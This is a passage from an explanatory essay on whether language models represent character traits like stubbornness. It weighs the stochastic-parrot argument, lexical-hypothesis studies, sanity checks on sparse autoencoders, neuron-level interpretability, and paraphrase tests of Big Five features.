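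Bender and Koller also limit the argument to systems that learn purely by predicting text. They accept that photographs or records of interaction could supply some meaning. They allow that a collection of Java programs might too, because it includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs. Somebody would still have to equip the learner to recognise the tests. Novels similarly pair a trait with behaviour when a narrator calls a woman stubborn and then describes what she does, but both halves of that pair are words. Today's chatbots also learn from human ratings, and many process images, so the strict argument applies best to text-only models before post-training.

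### The parrot argument from 2021 to 2026

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mostly about the risks and costs of ever larger models. They describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words from its training data, and they deny that its text is grounded in communicative intent, "any model of the world" or a model of the reader's state of mind. The denial of a world model matters most for traits, because a language model that represented a character as stubborn would have at least a small model of that character's world.

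Some sympathetic readers interpret that denial narrowly. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, allows that a language model may have a model of its own closed world, but holds that this internal model reflects how people talk rather than the outside world. On this reading, a language model could learn in great detail how people write about stubborn characters, and the parrot argument would still hold.

Bender maintained her position in a public debate in March 2025, which the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) summarises. She argued that a chatbot's output makes sense only because its users interpret it. In her view, exchanging text with a system tests only how closely it models its training data, and anyone who claims that it understands must not hide the data needed to check. Her opponent, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, called understanding a continuum. Bender's demand for open data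 also applies to claims about traits. If thousands of training stories feature a driver who ignores two warnings, a model might do well on the Marta example only because it resembles those stories, and only someone able to search the training text could find out.

In the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) argues that readers make sense of text by projecting a mind behind it. In one of her examples, a woman wondering whether to take her umbrella asks if it is raining. Her friend says yes, but then denies having told her to take it. Listeners can't tell from the words alone what he meant, so they use common sense and guesses about the speaker, and Bender argues that readers do the same with absent authors. The bridge passage never calls Marta stubborn, so on this view the reader supplies the stubbornness.

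The lecture does not discuss interpretability. The closest response comes from Bender and Koller (2020), who address the objection that neural representations are meaning too. They say that these representations capture semantic similarity, which only weakly reflects meaning, and lack an interpretation connecting them to the world. They accept that models probably learn something about meaning, which they call useful but incomplete. By this reasoning, feature 7071 in Gemma 2 9B shows that the model groups words with similar uses, which is less than knowing what stubbornness is.

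Commentators on both sides want the parrot argument to be clearer. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* describes it as refuted under some interpretations and still valid under others. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026), themselves critics of AI, want people to use the metaphor with "mechanistic precision". For character traits, a precise version would specify which regularities among words a model relies on and where relying on them would cause errors.

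### How a word's company becomes a vector

Words with similar meanings tend to turn up in similar company. Suppose somebody counts how often three words occur near each of three adjectives in a small collection of stories:

| | refused | again | agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| stubborn | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| obstinate | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| compliant | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Each row is a vector. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors a and b point the same way:

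cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the two lengths. The result is (24 + 24 + 0) / (10 × 5) = 0.96 for "stubborn" and "obstinate", and 18 / 50 = 0.36 for "stubborn" and "compliant". The first pair comes out as near-synonyms, although the counts contain no information about what the words mean.

Language models learn their vectors by predicting words instead of counting them, and a modern model computes a different vector for a word in each context. But words that can fill the same gaps in a sentence still tend to get similar vectors.

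### Personality structure without people

Personality psychologists had a reason to expect traits to show up in such vectors. According to the lexical hypothesis, people develop words for the personality differences that matter to them, so a language's vocabulary reflects the main ways personalities differ. Psychologists usually identify these by asking people to rate themselves or others on hundreds of adjectives, then looking for a few underlying dimensions. The best-known result is the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness.

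Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, used a language model to work out how personality adjectives relate to one another. They took 435 adjectives for which 899 sets of human ratings already existed, and put each one into a sentence with two blanks, such as "Those close to me say I have a … … and generous personality". They ran the sentences through Microsoft's DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks, and used its average activation at the two blanks (1,024 numbers) as the adjective's vector. They then correlated the vectors and extracted the main dimensions, as psychologists do with ratings.

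The first three dimensions, roughly agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness, matched those from the ratings with coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, where 1 means identical. By the guideline that Cutler and Condon follow, only 0.89 is high enough to count as fairly similar. Neuroticism and openness appeared weakly and inconsistently. The three dimensions remained after most changes to the sentence and the list of adjectives, but not after every change of model, since a model for classifying toxic comments yielded only one.

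This experiment supports the sceptic's case because the sentence describes no particular person, yet much of the structure of personality still appears. The correlations were also stronger than in the human ratings (0.25 on average against 0.09, ignoring the sign). Cutler and Condon infer that most of what raters share is a sense of how trait words relate to each other. If so, the resemblance that Geng and colleagues found between a model's trait directions and human ratings could arise because both reflect those relations between words.

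Psychologists had a similar dispute in the 1970s, when D'Andrade and Shweder argued that personality ratings largely reflect the raters' ideas about which words belong together, rather than the people they are rating. Cutler and Condon distance themselves from that claim and think the noise in the ratings more likely comes from real differences between people.

Cutler and Condon's result also does not show that simple counts would be enough. DeBERTa's vectors depend on the whole sentence, and the vector for "cold" was closest to those for "aloof", "detached" and "unfriendly", which match the word's meaning when applied to people. They deliberately avoided older methods that ignore context and so cannot separate the senses of a word like "patient".

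Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, gave a model personal stories instead of bare adjectives. For each story, they asked for one adjective describing the author's personality and recorded the log-probability of each of 100 trait adjectives as the answer. Some adjectives are unlikely answers whatever the story. In Llama 3.1 70B, the average log-probability was −5.7 for "introverted" and −20.0 for "unenvious", so they subtracted each adjective's average before extracting dimensions from the 208 stories.

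Five dimensions accounted for 74.3% of the variation, and each corresponded most closely to a different Big Five trait. With Llama 3.1 70B, the sign of a story's score on the matching dimension correctly identified the author's trait as high or low 79% of the time on average, against about 50% for guessing. However, GPT-4 had written the stories under instructions that set each of the five traits high or low, so the instructions had already built the five dimensions into the material. The dimensions also match the traits imperfectly, since "careless" has the largest positive weight on the extraversion dimension and "anxious" has the largest on the openness dimension.

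Stories with explicit trait words had been filtered out of the dataset, so the model was not just repeating an adjective from the text. It could still have relied on words typical of a trait, such as "party" in stories by extraverts. The experiment measured only output probabilities, so it cannot show whether this happened inside the model.

### A score with no person in it

A few weights are enough to make a crude stubbornness detector out of word statistics. Give each word the weight

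w = log₂(frequency near trait words / frequency in all text)

where the trait words are "stubborn" and its synonyms. If "refused" is four times as common near these words as elsewhere, its weight is 2. If "again" is twice as common, its weight is 1. If "stubborn" is itself eight times as common there, because writers who use one trait word often add another, its weight is 3. Let all other words have a weight of 0, and let the score of a text be the sum of its weights.

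"The stubborn clerk refused again" then scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. "The clerk refused the stubborn customer again" also scores 6, although the customer is now the stubborn one. "The stubborn rust refused to come off, so she scrubbed again" scores 6 too, although the only person in it may not be stubborn. The score ignores word order and does not record who did what.

A model that kept a running count of refusals in its activations could be mistaken for one that represents stubbornness. Stories about stubborn people contain more refusals than stories about compliant people, so the count would look like a direction for the trait, and a probe could use it to classify most stories correctly.

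The score does badly on the four passages, though. The passage about the stain gets 3, the one about Ines gets 1 for "again", and the ones about Marta and her brother get 0. A serious sceptic would therefore appeal to longer patterns, such as two warnings followed by "anyway", which a model could have learned from many stories. The table compares both versions of the sceptical view with the view that models represent traits.

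| Passage | Single-word score | Longer word patterns | Trait representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge | 0 | high, because "anyway" follows two warnings | high, even after rewording |
| The stain | 3 | high at "stubborn" | low |
| The good reason | 1 | about as high as the bridge | lower than the bridge |
| The brother | 0 | possibly still high after Marta's part of the story | low for him, high for Marta |

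Rewording the text is the best way to distinguish the two serious accounts. If the last sentence of the bridge passage became "Ten minutes later Marta was standing at the barrier", a pattern that depended on "anyway" would no longer apply, but a representation of her stubbornness should still be active. Other experiments do the reverse, putting words typical of a trait into unrelated text.

The stain example is a weaker test than it looks, because a model could have one feature for the word "stubborn" and another for the trait. The prediction for Ines is the least certain of the four, since a model might represent persistence and the lack of a good reason separately.

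### When a pattern might be a representation

The main reply to the sceptic is that representing a trait may consist in having a rich enough pattern over words. A model might have one pattern that covers ignored warnings, refused apologies and forty-year feuds but not stubborn stains. In a story about a stubborn character, Marta, the pattern would stay tied to her when her brother appears, and it would change what the model predicts she will do next. Calling this "only a word pattern" describes what the model learned it from. Human readers also learn about Marta entirely from words. Shai and colleagues trained networks only on tokens, yet the networks' activations came to track the hidden process that produced the tokens.

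The sceptic can answer that readers draw on more than text, since they have argued with stubborn people and use the word to talk about people they know. Bender and Koller borrow a comparison from Harnad, who pointed out that nobody could learn the meanings of Chinese words from a Chinese dictionary without already knowing some Chinese. Similarly, a model might get every relation among trait words right without any of the words referring to a person. This is a reason to doubt that a model knows what stubbornness is, but not a reason to expect it to make wrong predictions about Marta.

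When interpreting a model's activations, it is more useful to ask how rich its patterns are. Bender and Koller describe two tests on which BERT, a Google model from 2018, scored well by using shortcuts. On a test of reasoning about arguments, its accuracy fell to chance when researchers added copies of the items with one part negated, so that single words no longer gave away the answer. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it relied on the words the two sentences shared, and it did significantly worse than chance on items where those words suggested the wrong answer. A model's success with familiar kinds of stubborn character could rest on similar shortcuts.

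The sceptic can also ask what makes a pattern a representation. Rising with stubbornness in most texts can't be enough, because the crude score does that too, and it ranks a stain as more stubborn than Marta. Anyone replying to the sceptic therefore needs stricter criteria. But if the sceptic allows word patterns to be rich enough to meet any such criteria, they will make the same predictions as someone who believes in trait representations. The two then agree about how the model works and disagree only about whether to call it representation.

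## The case that features are products of the method

Some sceptics doubt that a stubbornness feature belongs to the model at all, which both sides of the dispute over word patterns assume. A sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary of features from any activations it is given, and subtracting one average activation from another nearly always gives a direction. A researcher who searches these results for stubbornness may therefore find a feature that seems to match, even if the model doesn't represent the trait.

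Probes, SAEs and even experiments that intervene on activations can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this problem to a neuroscience experiment from 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

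### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on random versions of the same models. In one version, they drew every weight at random, matching the mean and spread of the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the table that gives each input token its starting list of numbers, and randomised everything else. They also used Pythia as it was before training. As a control, they ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random list of numbers every time it occurred.

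For each dictionary, Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features. It then used each label to judge whether the feature was active on the marked tokens in a set of passages. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random single-layer models.

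The top examples for one feature, from layer 20 of a fully random network, all contained "Stark", as in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label, however, described nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Anyone who saw only the label would wrongly conclude that the network had a concept of authority.

A random network can do well on this test because identical tokens enter it as identical lists of numbers. The random weights scramble the list for "Stark" in a similar way each time, so an SAE can pick it out. In the control, each "Stark" had different numbers, and the scores fell to chance. Random layers may also make activations sparser than the inputs. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more.

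Trained and random networks, then, are alike mostly in having features that respond to particular words, but they differ in how many words a single feature covers. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from the early layers to the late ones in trained models but stayed low in random models. Only trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

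A random network could therefore easily produce a feature like no. 65465 in Llama, which appears to represent the word "stubborn". It is hard to see how it could produce a feature that is active both when someone ignores a road closure and when someone refuses to apologize, since the two passages need not share any distinctive token. Synonyms are an intermediate case. A network with trained embeddings and random layers starts with similar embeddings for "stubborn" and "obstinate", so a feature that covers both would not show that the layers had computed anything.

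### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the dictionary instead of the model. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. Then they trained four kinds of SAE on this data, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

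When all the directions were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the true directions. One of them, BatchTopK, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9% of the true directions. It keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

In a more realistic version of the experiment, the frequencies of the directions ranged from about 3 in a million to 6%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four kinds explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. If each kind found only the most common directions, the cutoff was a frequency of about 0.09% for TopK and about 3% for the others. Feature 7071, the best candidate for a stubbornness feature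 in Gemma 2 9B, is active on 0.113% of tokens. In this experiment, a trait that rare would have been close to TopK's cutoff and far below the others'. The cutoffs could be different in a real model, whose features are not independent of one another.

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted, using real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The "frozen decoder" version had random feature directions that never changed during training. The "frozen encoder" version had random encoder weights that stayed fixed, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. In the "soft-frozen decoder" version, the feature directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

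They used four standard measures:

| Measure | Handicapped SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| accuracy in predicting a feature's activity from its label | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| accuracy of the best single feature in classifying texts, for example by profession or news topic | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| success in changing one fact and leaving others alone, for example moving Paris to Japan without changing the language spoken there | 0.73 | 0.72 |

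One feature in a handicapped dictionary even had the label "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

These near-ties are less damaging than they look, because the soft-frozen version, which came closest overall, had a lot of freedom. Let r be a random starting direction and s a direction for some trait, perpendicular to r and also of length 1. The direction

d = 0.8r + 0.6s

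is within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with s. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, where an activation has 2,304 numbers, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen feature can therefore learn a great deal about a trait. With the decoder or the encoder fully frozen, the explained variance fell to about 0.6, and so did the score for changing facts. Classification with a single feature suffered least. At one setting it was 0.70 with a frozen decoder, the same as with full training.

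All the handicapped SAEs also worked on activations from a trained model. If Gemma represents kindness, a random combination of the numbers in its activations will sometimes pick up kindness. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. The results mean that good scores on these measures cannot establish that a dictionary has found the direction a model uses, but they do not suggest that models lack trait representations.

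### One match among a hundred thousand

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a dictionary's size alone can inflate classification scores, because some of its many features will match any given concept by chance.

Suppose a researcher writes six passages about stubborn people and six about compliant people, each about 700 tokens long. A feature that is active at random on one token in a thousand will be active somewhere in about half of such passages. The probability that it is active in all six stubborn passages and in none of the compliant ones is (1/2)¹², or 1 in 4,096. On average, a dictionary of 131,072 such features will contain

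131,072 / 4,096 = 32

that separate the two groups perfectly and have nothing to do with stubbornness.

Testing the features on new passages is an easy way to remove accidental matches. With ten more passages of each kind, the expected number of accidental matches falls to 32/2²⁰, or about 0.00003. But new passages don't help if they have the same flaw as the old ones. If all the stubborn people refuse something and none of the compliant people do, a feature for refusals will pass the test however many passages the researcher writes. To exclude it, the researcher needs some passages in which someone refuses for a good reason and others in which someone is stubborn without refusing anything.

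### Different random seeds

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If SAEs recover a model's own features, changing the seed should make little difference to the dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same MLP in Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They then paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize the overall similarity of the paired directions, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even when they compared nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in each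 appeared in none of the others.

Some of the features that appeared only once had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a judge model predicted its activity from the label with a score of 0.865. A dictionary might therefore lack a stubbornness feature only because of its seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

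How much the instability matters depends on which features are unstable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%. Many features reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group hardly ever did, and few were in between. The labels of unstable features often concerned fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the labels of stable features. Labels of stable features mentioned phrases more often (32.0%, compared with 4.1% for unstable features).

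Stable features also mattered more to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the rebuilt activations and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Removing unstable features did much less harm, even though the researchers removed four times as many of them to make up for their lower activity.

As a group, the unstable features nevertheless covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently. Something similar could happen with related traits. One dictionary might have features for "won't take advice" and "won't give up", and another for "resists authority" and "keeps at a task". No single feature would reappear, but both dictionaries would cover the same family of traits. This would fit the moderate version of the trait view (a shared space) better than the strong version (one feature per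 trait).

Agreement between seeds is also limited as evidence. All the SAEs have the same training objective, so they can all make the same mistake, such as merging stubbornness with driving when stubborn drivers are common in the training text. SAEs can also agree simply because they started from the same seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that this was true of every SAE in the original *Gemma Scope* collection, so similar features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 are weaker evidence than they seem.

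Gemma and Llama both have features related to stubbornness, which a shared random seed cannot explain. This makes it less likely that the features are an accident of the method. But the two models probably learned from many of the same web pages, and both may track only words.

### How size and sparsity divide a concept

The researcher also chooses how many features a dictionary has. Leask and colleagues (2025, as described by Gerasimov and colleagues and by Paulo and Belrose) compared dictionaries of different sizes. They found that a feature in a small dictionary could split into several more specific ones in a larger dictionary, as the San Francisco feature did in Claude 3 Sonnet. They also used a "meta SAE", a second SAE trained on the feature directions of the first, to break features into more specific parts. They concluded that SAE features are not canonical units, meaning that no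 single dictionary gives the correct list of features.

If a large dictionary had a feature for stubborn negotiators, a meta SAE might break it into "refusal", "repetition" and a kind of person. But if the features for different kinds of stubborn people all point partly in the same direction, that common direction may still come from the model.

Feature absorption is a harder problem because it leaves gaps in a feature that otherwise looks right. Paulo and Belrose mention a general feature for words that start with L and a specific feature for the token "lion". When both exist, the general feature may be inactive on "lion".

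The sparsity penalty can produce the same effect with stubbornness. Suppose a model represents stubbornness and toddlers by perpendicular unit vectors s and t, and its activation for a stubborn toddler is 5s + 5t. Separate features for s and t reconstruct this with strengths of 5 and 5, for a penalty of 10. A single feature for (s + t)/√2 reconstructs it with a strength of 5√2, for a penalty of about 7.1. If nearly all the toddlers in the training text are stubborn, the SAE can reduce its penalty by using the combined feature for them and keeping the stubbornness feature inactive.

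That stubbornness feature might be active on stubborn generals and detectives but not on stubborn toddlers. Its label would not reveal the gap, because the label is based on passages where the feature is active. If the dictionary also had a feature for drivers who ignore warnings, the stubbornness feature could be inactive on Marta. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model does not represent her as stubborn.

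Reading along the direction s would avoid this mistake, because the dot product of s and 5s + 5t is 5, the same as for any other equally stubborn person. Absorption may also be less common in some SAEs than in others. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of it in theirs, although they note that the existing test may not suit SAEs trained on the output of an MLP.

The limit on how many features can be active at once creates gaps too. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. In TopK SAEs for GPT-2, rare features stayed active 64.5% of the time when 32 features could be active at once, but only 49.7% when 128 could. Making the dictionary four times as large had almost no effect. With a higher limit, more features score only just above the cutoff, and a small change in wording can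 push them below it. Features closest to the cutoff became inactive 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it.

In this experiment, "rare" features were active on 0.5% to 5% of the sampled activations. Huang and colleagues left features below 0.5% out of these averages, and most of the stubbornness features on Neuronpedia are that rare. Their finding complicates the paraphrase tests that could separate trait features from word features. If a stubbornness feature becomes inactive when somebody rewords the story about Marta, the SAE's cutoff may be responsible.

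### What labels leave out

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the main claims of Templeton and colleagues using Llama 3.1 8B and published dictionaries with about 32,000 features per layer. They reproduced the basic results. A coffee feature in layer 18 was active on words for coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. A feature labeled as expressions of regret, mourning and sadness also behaved as its label suggested, so labels for abstract concepts can be accurate.

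Other labels were wrong or too broad. A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". A feature for Morocco was active on other words containing "mor". A third feature, labeled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was active on "exposure" in a sentence about photography. Ronge and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so the examples show that such errors happen but not how often.

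The coffin example looks like a failure of the label, not the feature. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the feature and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, it used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature consistently tracked the letters "coff", and only its label suggested a drink. A feature labelled "stubbornness" could likewise be a feature for the letters "born".

The usual test of labels can miss mistakes like this. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, a judge model reads the label and tries to identify which of 100 passages activate the feature. Half do, and the rest are random passages that don't. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "stubborn", but its label is "stubborn people". Few of the random passages will use the word or describe a stubborn person, so the judge will sort nearly all of them correctly and the label will get a high score. Exposing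 the error requires passages about stubborn people that don't use the word.

A label can also miss what a feature or neuron does to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" both in the name of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and as the name of a Gospel writer. The neuron's automatic description, which covers only when it is active, doesn't mention John. Something similar may explain why the layer 27 feature that promotes "stubbornly" has a label about rules and traditions.

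Researchers have also begun to translate directions into text without using example passages. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, added a feature's direction to the activations of a Gemma 3 model and trained the later layers to write the feature's label. They tested the model on 1,000 new features with high-quality labels from Neuronpedia. At best, the descriptions agreed with 56.1% of the labels for the 27-billion-parameter model and 17.1% for the 1-billion-parameter model. The method also worked with other dictionaries and, with an extra component to convert between activation spaces, with features from other models.

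The model that writes such a translation learned from labels that other models had inferred from top passages, so the translation is not an independent check on a stubbornness label. If those labels tend to be too broad, the model can learn to make its own too broad. It would also presumably write a fluent description of a random direction, so it needs a random baseline as much as an SAE does.

### Trait directions have some of the same problems

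A trait direction does not come from a dictionary, so dictionary size, seeds and absorption don't affect it. But it always separates the texts used to compute it. If v is the difference between the average activations of groups A and B, the gap between the groups' average readings along v is

v · (average A − average B) = ‖v‖²

This is positive unless the two averages are identical.

The gap can be large even when the two groups don't differ in any meaningful way. Suppose activations contain 3,584 numbers, as in the Qwen model that Geng and colleagues studied, and each number is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a researcher randomly assigns 50 texts to each group, the length of v will be about √(2 × 3,584 / 50), or 12, so the groups will be about 12 standard deviations apart along v. For new texts, the average gap will be zero. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer dimensions,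 but even with 200, the original groups would be nearly 3 standard deviations apart.

Testing the direction on new texts removes this effect, but the direction may still reflect differences in wording. Researchers can check for this by computing a direction from the same texts in an untrained version of the model. If that direction separates new stories about stubborn and compliant people just as well, the words alone are enough to explain the result. More generally, Méloux and colleagues recommend testing an explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

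The table shows which objections apply to SAE features, trait directions and single neurons.

| Objection | SAE features | Trait directions | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method would return something from any activations | yes | yes | no, because neurons are parts of the model |
| The researcher's settings shape the result | yes: dictionary size, seed and sparsity | yes: the choice of texts | much less |
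| Absorption leaves gaps | yes | no | no |
| One of many candidates may match by chance | yes | only if the researcher tries many layers or directions | yes |
| The name may be too broad | yes, if the label is | yes, for example if the "stubborn" texts are also ruder | yes, if the description is |

### Neurons and agreement between methods

Interest in single neurons has grown since October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can study neurons directly and often don't need dictionaries. He thinks the field misread the early evidence for superposition. One famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share.

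In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted positive and negative activity separately for each neuron. About 90% of these halves had one main function, and another 7% had two related functions. Many of the apparent mixtures seemed to arise because neurons extended their range during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron for "stubborn" might similarly extend to "wouldn't listen", which would make it harder to tell a word feature from a trait feature.

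The essay has had a mixed reception. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a top model's workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Newer models and better tools may explain much of the gap, but the gap also shows that whether a neuron counts as interpretable depends on the method.

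In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) provided more systematic evidence from neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons after running experiments on them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test has the same weakness as the test of SAE labels, because it also used random text for comparison. In a harder test, the researchers switched neurons off and replaced their activity with values predicted from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Shone and Dunlap, who studied the John neuron, found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

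These results make it more reasonable to look for traits among a model's neurons, but they don't imply that stubbornness has its own neuron. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and a trait could be spread across just as many.

Agreement between methods that rest on different assumptions is better evidence than a high score from any one of them. SAEs are built on the assumption that few features are active at once, and a trait direction depends on the contrast the researcher chooses, while studying individual neurons requires neither. Shabalin and Piotrowski found some agreement between transcoder features and neurons, and Marks and colleagues report some between a direction for "evil" and more specific features.

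A similar check for stubbornness would compare a trait direction with the direction of an SAE feature from the same layer. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.017, so a similarity of 0.3 would be hard to explain by chance. But activations in real models often share a few strong directions, so the researcher should also compare the SAE feature with directions for unrelated traits such as generosity. The trait direction and the feature's label should come from different texts, because if both came from the same stories, they could agree because those stories were full of refusals or drivers.

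## Whether trait features respond to traits or to trait words

A stubbornness feature could respond to stubborn behavior in a story, to "stubborn" and similar words, or to both. Trait directions do respond to words. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) computed directions for the Big Five from questionnaire items and applied them to adjectives known to belong to the high or low end of each trait. The directions cleanly separated the two ends, most clearly in the middle to late layers. This would happen whether the directions represented the traits that the adjectives describe or only vocabulary. Distinguishing these possibilities requires texts that separate a trait from its words, such as the bridge and stain passages.

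### Two reactions to the same situation

The most direct evidence about traits comes from *From Representations to Behaviors*, in which Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) searched for Big Five features in an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They had another model write pairs of sentences that begin with the same situation but describe different reactions, so that differences in setting would not be mistaken for differences in character. In one pair, someone needs reassurance after a break-up. The agreeable narrator offers "warm, empathetic support", while the disagreeable one prefers logic to comfort.

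The psychological scheme they used divides each trait into six facets, such as dutifulness and self-discipline for conscientiousness. Three experts checked which facet each situation brought out, and the researchers spread 500 pairs per trait evenly over the facets. They ran the pairs through the model and a published SAE, and counted the texts in which each feature was active on at least one token. A feature became a candidate if

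|N_high − N_low| ≥ 80 and max(N_high, N_low) ≥ 100

where N_high is the number of high-trait texts that activated it, out of 500, and N_low is the number of low-trait texts.

Chance would rarely produce a gap of 80. For a feature that is active at random on half of all texts, the gap has a standard deviation of √(2 × 500 × 0.25), or about 16, so 80 is five standard deviations. With this many texts, accidental matches are a smaller worry than words that the high-trait texts share.

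Zhang and colleagues then steered the model with the candidates and kept those that visibly changed the trait in its answers to at least one of six questions. Three psychologists checked 723 candidates and accepted 138, or about 28 per trait. This fits the moderate version of the trait view better than the strong one.

### What survived rewriting

For each trait, the researchers examined one feature more closely. They had a model paraphrase all 500 pairs, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure but keeping the situations and reactions the same, and then counted again.

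| Trait | Original texts: high / low (gap) | Rewritten texts: high / low (gap) | Common tokens where the feature peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 202 / 45 (157) | 224 / 64 (160) | "gently", "offer", "empathy" |
| Conscientiousness | 347 / 31 (316) | 349 / 20 (329) | full stop |
| Extraversion | 429 / 110 (319) | 446 / 148 (298) | "energy", "enthusiasm" |
| Neuroticism | 322 / 48 (274) | 252 / 101 (151) | "feel", "unable", "overwhelmed" |
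| Openness | 234 / 102 (132) | 208 / 113 (95) | "unconventional", "norms", "conventional" |

All five gaps stayed above the threshold of 80, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the features capture the meaning of the traits. The gap for conscientiousness grew slightly, but the gap for neuroticism shrank by 45%, because the feature was active on 70 fewer neurotic reactions and 53 more calm ones. The openness feature barely passed the threshold. It also peaks on "conventional" and "traditional", so it may track the topic of convention rather than openness to new things.

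Two things weaken this test. First, the researchers selected the features on the same pairs that they then rewrote. If the conscientious narrators mostly make plans and the careless ones mostly put things off, a feature for planning will pass before and after rewriting. Ruling this out requires testing the features on new situations, which the researchers used only when steering. Second, the counts include any activity above zero, so a feature could become much weaker after rewriting and still be counted as active on just as many texts.

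More seriously, the rewriting instructions did not forbid trait words. In the published example, the narrator's "warm, empathetic support" becomes "gentle, understanding encouragement" and "compassion". The agreeableness feature often peaks on "gently" and "compassion". The test therefore shows that the feature does not depend on one particular word, but a feature that responds to many words about kindness could also pass.

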